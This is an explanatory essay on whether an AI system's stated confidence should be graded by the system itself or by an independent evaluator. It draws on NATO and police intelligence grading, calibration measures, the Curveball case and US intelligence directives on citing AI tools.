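# Who should grade an AI system's confidence: the system itself or an independent evaluator?

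## What do the two intelligence grades measure, and what does an AI system's confidence figure measure?

Intelligence services receive a lot of information that they cannot check immediately, so many of them give each incoming report two grades. A letter from A to F records how reliable the source is, and a number from 1 to 6 records how likely the information is to be true, given what else the service knows. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can attach a figure such as "95% confident" to their own answers. This figure measures something different from either grade, though a reader who sees it in a report may mistake it for one. The easiest way to see the difference is to follow one report as it passes from person to person.

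### One report and the people who handle it

In an invented case, a truck driver tells an intelligence officer that he saw six fuel tankers in a disused quarry on Tuesday night. The driver is the source. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016) uses the word for things as well as people, so a document or a camera can also be a source. The officer, called the handler or collector, asks how he knows and then writes, "Source saw six fuel tankers in the quarry at about 23:00 on Tuesday." She adds that the driver said he was certain because he had counted them twice.

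The report goes to an analyst, who sets it beside other reports and works out what the tankers might mean. Somewhere along the way a person has to grade it, and that person is the evaluator. This is a role and not a post. The handler may fill it for the letter, since she knows the driver's record, and the analyst may fill it for the number, since he has the file on the quarry. British police divide the work in a similar way. Under the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, the officer who received the information questions the source and assigns the first grades, and an intelligence unit then assesses the report further. (The police scale is a different one: its number describes the source, and its letter describes how the source came by the information.)

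The driver has given this handler eight earlier reports, and seven proved accurate, so she grades him B. The analyst has no second report of tankers, but the armed group in the area has stored fuel in quarries before, so he gives the information a 3. The report's combined grade is B3. The text records how certain the driver is, but his certainty is not used as a grade, because a source can deceive or can misjudge what he saw.

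### What the letters and numbers mean

NATO's later doctrine gives little more than a label for each grade. The table paraphrases the fuller definitions in STANAG 2511, a standardization agreement from January 2003, whose wording Valentina Dragos posted to a research forum.

| Grade | Label | When the evaluator gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted, and users can depend on it with confidence |
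| B | Usually reliable | The source has succeeded in the past, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and can place some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source's past record deserves no confidence at all |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has not used the source before |
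| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The item certainly comes from a different source than the information already on file |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is not certain, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the item likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is too thin for a higher grade, but the item fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The item tends to conflict with earlier reports or with established behaviour |
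| 5 | Improbable | The item positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The file offers nothing to compare the item with; the evaluator uses 6 only if no other number fits |

The letter grades A to E describe how a source has performed so far. F means there is no past performance to describe, so it does not rank below E. A stranger who telephones with the same story about tankers gets an F even if he is honest. NATO advises caution with such casual sources because the collector has no reporting history to check them against.

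The number depends on whether the new item agrees with earlier reports, or with what the target normally does. None of the six definitions mentions how sure the source was. The number can therefore change while the source and the item stay the same. If a drone photographs the tankers on Wednesday, the driver's report moves from 3 to 1. If someone finds a survey in the file showing that the quarry has been under ten metres of water since spring, the report moves from 3 to 5.

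Under the 2003 definition, grade 1 depends on whether an item comes from somewhere other than the information already held. Two independent sources can meet this condition and still both be wrong, for instance if both saw the same dummy tankers. A ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1) replaces the label "confirmed by other sources" with "completely credible", while the 2016 doctrine still uses the older wording. The newer label describes how strongly the evaluator believes the item rather than what the evaluator found, which makes it much easier to confuse with a figure like 99%.

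Both doctrines require the evaluator to judge reliability and credibility separately, so that neither grade affects the other. An item from a usually reliable source may be graded B2 if it is probably true, or B6 if there is nothing to compare it with. NATO notes that a normally impeccable source sometimes passes on false information, and that a true item does not show that its source is completely reliable. The source's access to the information bears on both grades. For example, a technician's account of what a weapon can do carries more weight than that of a passer-by outside the factory. According to the same passage, the rating depends partly on the evaluator's subjective judgment, so two competent evaluators can grade one report differently.

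Neither scale contains a percentage. AJP-2.1 uses percentages for the conclusions that analysts draw after grading, where "likely" covers 60% to 90% and "highly likely" covers anything above 90%. It also gives analysts a separate three-level scale of confidence, which describes the evidence behind a conclusion. High confidence requires good information from several collection capabilities, while low confidence means the information is fragmentary or comes from collectors of dubious reliability. The word "confidence" can therefore mislead people who move between the two fields. An AI system's "90% confidence" is what NATO would call a probability, and it contains no information about how much evidence lies behind it.

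### Three ways to get a figure from a language model

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Researchers use this process to obtain three kinds of confidence figures, which *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) lists as token-level, consistency-level and self-verbalized. Suppose the analyst asks a model which company holds the lease on the quarry, and the model answers "Norvik Stone".

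The analyst can ask the model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model the question and its own full response, requests a number from 0 to 100, and divides it by 100. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collect the answer and the probability in a single reply. A prompt can also offer phrases instead of numbers. The one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. All of these methods produce stated confidence, which the model generates like any other text. A written "95" need not match the probabilities that the model computed for its answer, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the wording of the request affects how well the number fits the facts.

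A second method ignores the written number and uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model gave "Norvik" a probability of 0.4 and then gave "Stone" 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Longer answers would score lower just because of their length, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, which for two tokens is the square root of the product, here 0.6. This figure measures how expected the exact wording was at that point in the text. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that the answer's phrasing, its length and the method of combining the token probabilities can all distort it.

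A variant of the token figure, called P(True), comes closer to measuring whether an answer is true. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True" before the model writes anything. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds together the probabilities of the common spellings of "True", and likewise of "False", with and without capitals or a leading space, so that the result does not depend on which spelling the model favors.

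The remaining kind of figure measures agreement among repeated answers. The analyst asks the model the lease question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the model answers "Norvik Stone" eight times, the figure is 0.8. For longer answers, the researcher has to decide when two replies agree, and may compare their wording or their meaning. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the reasoning that a confident model should give stable answers, but acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that learned a wrong fact in training can repeat it all ten times.

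Of these figures, only the stated confidence is a statement by the system. Token probabilities and agreement rates are measurements that others take of it. Roughly the same distinction applies to the driver. He can tell the handler that he is certain, but she can also notice that he hesitated over the number six, or ask him again a week later to see whether he still gives it. His hesitation and consistency are evidence about him, but he has not asserted either.

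*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they give direct access to what the model has learned and do not rely on its ability to report its own uncertainty. But a token figure means very little without an account of how it was obtained, because it also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang took five open models and four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The answers' token figures averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

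### How to score a set of figures

One answer cannot show whether a system's confidence figures are accurate, because even a system that is right 90% of the time when it states 90% will sometimes be wrong. Researchers therefore collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the figures. The marks have to come from outside the model. *Position* (2026) describes calibration as a form of self-description, and adds that the model cannot compute its accuracy by itself.

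Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had stated 70% each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated. When confidence varies from answer to answer, researchers commonly group the answers into confidence bins, such as 80 to 90%, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. They call this average the expected calibration error.

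The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90%, each of the 70 correct answers contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and the average is 0.25. At 70%, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.49, the total is 6.3 + 14.7 = 21, and the average is 0.21. In this example, the overconfident 90% figures score no better than stating 50% for every answer, which would also average 0.25.

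If 70% of the answers are right and the system states the same probability p for every answer, the Brier score equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest, and therefore best, only when p is 0.7. A scoring method is called a proper scoring rule when, as here, a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it believes.

The leftover 0.21 reflects a lack of discrimination, the capacity to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A system that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the analyst decide which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and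 0.5 is chance. If every answer has the same figure, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

The next table compares four invented systems. All of them give the same 100 answers, and the same 70 are right.

| Stated confidence | Average calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
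| 99% for the first of those groups, 95% for the second | 27 points | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The system in the bottom row has the worst Brier score of the four, although it sorts its answers exactly as well as the best one. An analyst who knew how often it was right at each confidence level could correct its figures, reading "99%" as 90% and "95%" as 50%. No such correction can help the systems in the top two rows sort their answers, because each gives every answer the same figure.

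In practice, some confidence figures hardly vary. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger and newer models need separate measurement. Discrimination also depends on how confidence is measured. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the preceding text raised the average AUROC of the token figures from 0.568 to 0.757, although the answers stayed the same.

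### Confidence, chance and grade

If the model states 90% confidence in its answer about the quarry's lease, that figure is a fact about the model's output. It stays 90% whatever the land registry holds, just as the driver still said "certain" even if the quarry was empty.

The chance that the claim is true depends on what the person estimating it knows. Suppose earlier checks found that 70 out of 100 answers of this kind were correct when the model gave 90% confidence. A reader with no other information should then put the chance near 70%. A reader who also has a current registry extract naming another company should put it far lower, though the model's figure would still be 90%.

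The evaluator grades the claim by comparing it with the file, using the definitions that apply to the driver's tankers. If the file contains the registry extract, the evaluator would grade the claim 5. If the file is empty, the right grade is 6 because there is nothing to compare the claim with, even though the claim still has about a 70% chance of being true, based on the system's past record. The same answer can therefore have a stated confidence of 90%, a 70% chance of being true and a credibility grade of 6 without contradiction.

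## Why does intelligence doctrine give the grade to someone other than the source?

Military and police doctrine leaves nearly all of this grading to people other than the source, with one exception for police officers. The relevant passages specify who grades but give little explanation, so the reasons have to come from the definitions of the grades and the advice on handling sources. For example, an evaluator who gives a claim a 6 because the file has nothing to compare it with must first check the file, which the truck driver who reported the fuel tankers cannot do.

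### Who assigns the grade

In NATO's procedures, collectors deliver the information, staff group related items, and an evaluator rates each item before anyone analyzes it. The source has no part in this evaluation. Staff may skip the written rating, but analysts should then do the same evaluation in their heads.

In the British police, grading starts earlier, with the officer who hears the information. The College of Policing tells that officer to separate what the source witnessed from what somebody told him. If the driver saw the tankers himself, the police letter is A. If he heard about them from his brother, it is C, or B if first-hand intelligence from a different original source confirms the story. The officer may call the driver "reliable" only if the driver is competent and his past information has proved true.

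The U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006) uses the same letters and numbers as NATO. Its appendix on the codes defines them without naming a grader, but an earlier chapter allows analysts to assign them. Before they do, the collector judges everything the source says against what is known about the source and the situation, and the team leader and two higher offices review the reports for inconsistencies and truthfulness. If a report is too urgent to wait, units may receive its text marked "unevaluated information, not finally evaluated intelligence."

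The source still influences the grade under all these procedures, but someone else assigns it. The police officer asks the driver "How do you know?" and writes A or C depending on the answer.

### The evaluator can compare the report with others

The driver does not know that a drone photographed the quarry on Wednesday, so he cannot know that his report now deserves a 1. He cannot know his letter grade either, because the U.S. Army bases it on the source's previous reporting. He may remember what he reported last spring, but only the service knows what its follow-up found.

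The driver could do some of the checks without the file. The Army's definitions include whether an item is "logical in itself", and he could test his own story for that. However, each grade from 1 to 5 also depends on what other information exists, so a coherent story is not enough to determine the grade.

The manual also describes control questions, whose answers the service has recently confirmed from other sources. The collector mixes them with ordinary questions to test whether the source is truthful, which works best if the source cannot tell which ones are tests. An answer that differs from the confirmed one does not prove that he lied. He may have misunderstood, invented something to please the collector, or relied on outdated information. He may also be right, because the situation has changed since the service confirmed its answer, so even an evaluator with a full file can misjudge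 a true report.

This reason applies only if the source cannot see the other reports. An AI system with access to the service's database could make some of the comparisons itself, so lack of access would not be a good argument against letting it grade.

### The source may gain from being believed

Some sources want money, protection or revenge. The U.S. Army tells collectors to be suspicious of information that serves the source or his group, such as a report that contains exactly what he needs to earn a promised reward. A source who works mainly for money may be tempted to fabricate, and another may report what the local newspaper has already printed. Collectors have to tell the source that someone will check his information, and then watch how he reacts.

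A source who invents a report to get paid has the same motive to give it a high grade. Suppose a service receives 100 reports from paid sources, 70 true and 30 invented. If every source gives his own report the highest grade, 1, then 70% of the reports graded 1 are true. The service would have expected the same share without grades, so it learns nothing from them.

According to the manual, a motive to lie does not make a report false, and collectors should verify self-serving information rather than discard it. Motive also doesn't explain why every source is kept from grading his own report. A passer-by with nothing to gain doesn't grade his either, and he can still miscount the tankers. Handlers can have interests of their own, so having them assign the grade reduces the problem without removing it.

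### Readers need one standard for many sources

Two drivers may both say they are certain, although one has been right in nine reports out of ten and the other in five. A reader who graded them on that claim would trust them equally, but an evaluator who has both records can give the second driver a lower letter grade.

Readers often cannot make this correction themselves because they do not know who the source is. The College of Policing tells staff to write the text of a report so that it does not reveal the source's identity, whether the source was a person or a device, or how close the source was to the events. A partner agency may therefore read that six tankers were in the quarry without learning whether a driver or a camera saw them. The agency learns most of what it knows about the source from the grades, and the college describes the standard process as a way to give police and partner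 agencies a shared confidence.

But a shared scale does not guarantee that two evaluators will agree, because its definitions vary. NATO's 2003 wording gives a 4 to items that tend to conflict with what is already known. In the U.S. Army's version, a 4 means the item is possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject. An odd story about a place with no other information on file could get a 6 under NATO's definition and a 4 under the Army's.

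The need for a common standard is a reason to use trained graders who share the same definitions. It does not rule out sources grading their own information if they have that training, as police officers sometimes do.

### A source's certainty is already in the report

In the handler's report, the claim about six tankers and the certainty about it both come from the driver. If the evaluator gave the claim a 1 because the driver was certain, it would look to the reader as if another source had confirmed it.

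NATO warns of a related problem called circular reporting, which can arise when many offices retransmit one source's report. Someone who receives several versions may mistake them for separate reports that agree. Using the driver's certainty as his grade would be a smaller case of the same error, because it would count his word twice.

If the driver's record shows that he is right more often when he is certain than when he hesitates, the evaluator can treat his certainty as evidence and give it as much weight as the record supports. Without such a record, it is hard to know how much weight to give his certainty.

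This argument applies even to an honest source with nothing to gain. It shows that a source's certainty is not independent confirmation, but the source could still be a good judge of its own statements. The only way to find out is to compare its certainty with the results.

### When the source and the evaluator are the same person

Sources sometimes grade their own information. The College of Policing tells officers on patrol to grade what they have seen as A, which makes each officer both the source and the evaluator.

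Suppose an officer sees a man hand a package to a driver behind a shop at ten in the evening. The officer grades the information A because he saw the handover himself. The grade shows how he got the information, and he knows better than anyone whether he saw the handover or heard about it from a colleague. It does not mean that the package contained drugs or that he read the license plate correctly in the dark.

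Other police grades require more than this. For example, a grade of B requires separate confirmation, and an E, "suspected to be false", requires a reason to believe that the information is wrong, however the source came by it. Even when the officer has graded his own observation, the intelligence unit checks the report's origin and quality.

The U.S. Army also relies on sources to say where their information came from. It treats hearsay as less reliable than first-hand knowledge, and the collector records who told the source, when and in what circumstances. Most of these details can only come from the source, but the collector can compare them with the source's known activities. If the source says he heard something at a meeting in the capital on a day he was at work in another town, the collector has reason to doubt him.

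A more accurate rule is that a source may describe how it got its information, and a police officer may even grade this, but someone else judges how reliable the source is and whether the information is likely to be true.

### The Curveball case

This rule gives no protection if each office assumes that another is checking the source. That happened before the Iraq war with an informant whom American intelligence called Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had left Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the United States through the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

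Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence branch, the Defense HUMINT Service, circulated almost 100 reports from the source known as Curveball. He said Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons and that one had begun production as early as 1997. DIA director Jacoby wrote in his memo *CURVEBALL Background* (2005) that Curveball had claimed to be a project manager who helped design the plants. Curveball also said he was present in 1998 when an accident at one of them killed 12 workers.

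The German service would not let American officers question him, and said that he refused to speak to Americans. This made him harder to check, but the CIA routinely tried to assess even sources it could not meet, while Defense HUMINT did not try to assess him. Its officials saw their own service as a conduit and thought that validating a source was the analysts' job, which the analysts had done if they believed the information. Jacoby likewise described the DIA's role as limited to passing on questions and publishing the resulting reports.

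Analysts at the CIA's weapons intelligence center, WINPAC, compared Curveball's reports with satellite images and earlier intelligence and found the technical details plausible. But this comparison could not show whether he had held the job he described, what he wanted, or whether someone was directing him. Answering those questions required people who work with sources.

The analysts had assessed the number, but Defense HUMINT treated their answer as if it also settled the letter. NATO's rule that neither grade should influence the other forbids this. The confusion carried over to readers of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American agencies, which described Curveball as a defector the agencies deemed credible. "Credible" apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a reader who didn't know this would have taken it as a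 judgment of the man.

There had been warnings by then. An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001, the Germans reported that they could not control him or find him. That year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. In April 2002, another foreign service wrote that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. None of this proved that he was lying. Drinking and unreliable behavior are poor evidence of whether his claims about biological weapons were true, and both foreign services continued to officially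 support his reporting.

The disagreement surfaced at a CIA meeting on December 19, 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with the German service argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She said his reports had improved suspiciously over time and had tailed off after he received the right to stay in his new country. A WINPAC analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The officer answered that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

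The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and his draft summary played down the doubts. The officer later said she had also taken her concerns to James Pavitt, head of the CIA's operations directorate, and that he told her the judgment belonged to the analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but agreed with the principle. The decision thus went back to the analysts, who could assess the reports but not test the source. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Germans refused to certify the information and would not give the CIA the original transcripts of their interviews. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations on February 5, 2003.

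The people involved still disagree about who knew of the doubts. The chief of the division said that, shortly before the speech, he told the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. In *Statement of John E. McLaughlin* (2005), McLaughlin replied that he did not remember such a conversation and had received no written warning. He argued that officers who had heard this about Curveball from the foreign service should have issued a formal notice immediately. Whichever account is right, people shared the doubts in conversations and emails, and someone reading Curveball's reports would not have seen them.

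Even a formal notice might not have been enough. Another informant had given a single report that seemed to support Curveball's. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued a notice that this man was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize which report it concerned. They began using the report again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate and Powell's speech.

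After the invasion, investigators found Curveball's former supervisors in Iraq, who had fired him in 1995, the año he said their office started the secret program. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed 1998 accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and asked about the wall, which foreign services had pointed out three years earlier. He could not explain it. The agency withdrew his reports in May and suspected that he had invented them to win permanent asylum.

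## Is an AI system a source, a sensor or an analyst?

Defense HUMINT misjudged its own role when it left analysts to check Curveball. An AI system's role is even easier to mistake, because a single reply can contain a reading from an image, second-hand information and a judgment. The role determines how far the system may assess itself. Under doctrine, analysts are expected to state their confidence in their own conclusions, a source may describe its information but others assign the grade, and a sensor is rated on what the service knows about the equipment.

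Suppose a roadside camera photographs a fuel truck leaving a quarry at night. An analyst gives the photograph and the truck driver's report to a language model that can process images. The model outputs three statements and a confidence level for each.

| Statement | Stated confidence | Role | What the figure can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck's license plate is KDR 4718 | 96% | Sensor | Choosing which readings a person should check and, after testing, looking up how often such readings are right |
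| A tanker of this model holds 30,000 liters | 92% | Source | Choosing which facts to look up first |
| The armed group plans to move its fuel this month | 75% | Analyst | A first estimate of likelihood, which a human analyst accepts or changes |

### A license plate read from a photograph

When information comes from a sensor, such as a camera or a radar, NATO bases the rating partly on the known accuracy of that particular system. NATO's procedures do not explain how to determine this accuracy, but the obvious way is to test the system on cases with known answers.

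Suppose the service has tested the model on photographs of trucks with known plates, and has counted only the readings with a confidence score of 95% or more. In daylight, 485 of 500 such readings were correct, or 97%. At night, 140 of 200 were correct, or 70%. The camera photographed the truck at night, so the service should put the chance of a correct reading near 70%, although the model's confidence score was 96%. The combined accuracy for day and night, 625 of 700 or 89%, would also be too high for a night photograph.

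The stated confidence can still be useful, but the service can't tell that from the figure alone. If the test shows that readings below 95% are wrong more often than those above it, the service can send the lower ones to a person and save time on the rest.

A correct reading can also misidentify the truck, because someone may have fitted a stolen plate. NATO tells intelligence staff to make sure commanders understand the limits of each collection capability and how easily an adversary could deceive it. A test on trucks with genuine plates measures how well the model reads characters, but not how often plates in this area are stolen.

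The results may also go out of date, since a supplier can replace a model without changing its name or interface. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, addresses this in its directive ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive requires agencies to test their AI continuously or at intervals they choose, to find unexpected changes in performance. It also requires periodic audits, whose results agency staff must be able to review and verify.

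### A fact recalled from training

The tanker's capacity is not visible in the photograph. The model produced the figure from patterns it learned in training, and its answer does not identify the text those patterns came from. The statement therefore resembles hearsay whose original source is unknown.

U.S. rules on describing sources predate today's language models but are broad enough to cover a statement from one. ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a source as an originator or a separate piece of information that contributes to an analysis. Its examples include a person, a database and a tweet. When a source's quality matters to a judgment, the analyst includes a source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's quality or credibility. The descriptor can cover the accuracy and age of the information, the source's access, motives,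 biases and expertise, and whether anyone has validated the source. This list doesn't include the source's own certainty, but it is not exhaustive.

The directive also requires analysts to take the descriptor for an intelligence or diplomatic source from the source document and to explain any substantial change. The truck driver's descriptor would come from his handler's report, so it would reflect her knowledge of him. A language model's only source document may be its own reply. An analyst who copied "92% confident" from that reply into the descriptor would be relying on the model's assessment of its own quality. Analysts may write their own descriptors for publicly available information, and a useful one for the model would give its record on similar questions.

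Analysts often have a better option, because ODNI tells them to cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For a tanker's capacity, that could be the manufacturer's data sheet. If the sheet confirms the model's figure of 30,000 liters, the analyst can cite the sheet and leave the model's 92% confidence out of the assessment. A figure of 20,000 on the sheet would mean the model's answer was wrong despite the 92%.

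The model's stated confidence is most useful before anyone has looked for the sheet. If the reply contained 50 recalled facts and the analyst had time to look up ten, he could begin with those with the lowest stated confidence, provided that earlier checks had shown that the model's figures tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. He should also look up any fact on which the conclusion depends, even if its stated confidence is 99%.

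If he finds no original document, the model remains the source, and he needs to keep what it wrote. ICD 206 requires agencies to preserve a record of changeable or short-lived sources for at least a year, and gives a chat transcript as an example. This matters for language models because the same question may get a different answer the next day.

### A judgment about intent

The model's third statement, about what the armed group intends, is a conclusion from other information, like the statements analysts write. No photograph shows that intent, and no data sheet covers it. Under the U.S. directive ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, analysts must assess their own conclusions by stating how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment.

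Like NATO, the directive separates likelihood from confidence. It defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood. The model's 75% is a likelihood, in ODNI's "likely" band (55 to 80%).

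A human analyst who wrote the third statement would have to explain much more. He should name the causes of his uncertainty, including that he has only one photograph and one witness. If his conclusion depends on an assumption, for example that the tankers are full, he should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. He should consider alternatives, such as the group selling the fuel or moving it because the quarry floods every autumn. He should also identify developments that would change his estimate, such as the group hiring more drivers.

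A language model can write all of this too if asked. Its explanation may not describe how it arrived at 75%, but a reviewer can at least check whether the evidence it mentions exists and supports the conclusion, which isn't possible when the model gives only a figure.

Even human analysts have their work checked by others. Under ICD 203, each agency must run a program to evaluate its analytic products against the directive's standards. ODNI periodically reviews products across all the agencies, reports the findings to Congress and the agencies concerned, and has an ombuds who hears analysts' concerns about bias or political pressure. NATO's procedures also recommend peer review and periodic checks, sometimes by people who took no part in the analysis.

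These reviews can find a missing assumption or a weak argument, but a well-argued report may still contain poor probabilities. To find out whether an analyst's 75% judgments come true about 75% of the time, someone has to compare them with what happened, as researchers do with a model's answers. The analyst cannot tell by rereading his reports, because the events happened after he wrote them.

The model's third statement would be hard to score in this way. If the fuel is still in the quarry next month, the group may never have planned to move it, or may have changed its mind. Under ICD 203, analysts should reduce ambiguity by addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly because clear judgments can later be assessed for accuracy. "The group will move at least half its fuel out of the quarry by October 31" would be clearer and easier to score than a statement about a plan.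 Enough such forecasts would give the model a record, but only for this model and this kind of question.

Even with a good record, the model would not be an analyst in the full sense. Under ODNI's AI directive, agency staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. The 75% should therefore enter the assessment only if a human analyst adopts it as his own estimate and can defend it. The directive largely exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, but an analyst who uses one still has to meet ICD 203.

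### What U.S. rules require when an analyst cites an AI tool

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, a more specific rule that took effect on December 2, 2024, governs how agencies cite public information, commercial data and the intelligence they derive from both. According to Federal News Network, it covers generative AI as well as classification models, which sort items into categories such as "tanker" and "not a tanker". Pangea Research's guide to the standard says that it treats AI tools as sources and that the 2017 version did not mention AI.

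For classifiers, the important figure is a measured accuracy rate. Ervin Zubic's guide *ICS 206–01* lists what analysts should document for an AI tool: its name, model version and relevant settings, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked items that the classifier marked correctly. Recall is the share of items it should have marked that it actually marked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show tankers, and the classifier marks 90 photographs, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%.

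A reader also needs to know how many of the test photographs showed tankers. In this test, the classifier wrongly marked 9 of the 900 photographs without tankers, or 1%. If it performs equally well along a road where only 10 of 1,000 photographs show tankers, it will correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 10 others. Its precision will fall to about 45%, even though the classifier is no worse than before.

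Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI, which is quite different. It names the platform and gives the prompt, which requests a formal report on the city of Beijing with citations from National Geographic, but it includes no accuracy rate or confidence figure. A reader could put the same question to the same platform, but could not tell how often its answers are right. For a human source, the equivalent would be to record the driver's name and the handler's question but not the driver's track record.

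These accounts give little support for treating a chatbot's stated confidence as part of a citation. Pangea Research does mention a confidence score, but in an example about a police analyst using facial recognition, who should document the score along with the system's accuracy rate and the database it searched. The standard binds intelligence agencies, so this example shows how Pangea Research would apply its principles elsewhere and is weak evidence of what the standard requires.

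The AI directive of January 2025, issued a few weeks later, also sets no rule for confidence figures. It requires agencies to design and use AI so that staff can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 where these apply. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent this.

More guidance may follow. Jason Barrett, who leads open-source work for the U.S. intelligence agencies, called the 2024 standard "the first of several updates" in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, whose latest dated change is from March 2025, shows no newer version of the standard. How to apply the analytic standards to language models is also unsettled. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic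 Tradecraft Standards*, a U.S. Air Force unit raises the research question of how to verify that a model complies with ICD 203.

### When one system does all three jobs

Dividing the model's reply into three roles may seem artificial, since the same model produced every statement. Even its reading of the plate may be partly an inference. If the last digit is blurred, the model may supply one that fits a plate mentioned elsewhere in the material the analyst gave it, and the result would still look like a sensor reading.

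However, the roles describe statements, and a person can also fill more than one. NATO's procedures quote the maxim "every soldier a sensor", but a soldier who sees a truck may also remember how much it holds and guess where it is going. ICD 203 requires a report to distinguish the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments, even when one person wrote all of it. The role determines how the evaluator checks a statement: for a sensor, by testing the system on known plates; for a source, by finding the data sheet; and for an analyst, by comparing forecasts with events.

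A good record in one role should not raise trust in another. A driver who counts trucks accurately may know nothing about the armed group's plans, and a model's accuracy at reading license plates by day is not evidence that it can predict what the group will do. The evaluator therefore needs a separate record for each kind of statement.

The analyst can partly test whether the model has mixed the roles. He can give it the photograph alone and ask for the plate, then ask again after adding the driver's report and a list of suspected vehicles. If the reading changes from KDR 4716 to KDR 4718, and the second plate is on the list, he should not count the second reading as independent support for the list. If the reading stays the same, the added material probably did not determine it, but the model may still have filled in the digit from something it learned in training.

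Even when the statements are separated, an error in one can affect another. Suppose the plate KDR 4718 belongs to a company that works for the armed group, and this is the main reason to think the group will move its fuel. The analyst accepts the model's 75% chance of a move if the plate reading is correct, but would put the chance at 20% if the reading is wrong. If he trusts the stated 96% confidence in the reading, the overall chance is 0.96 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.20, or about 73%. If he uses the tested accuracy of 70% instead, it is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.20, or about 59%.

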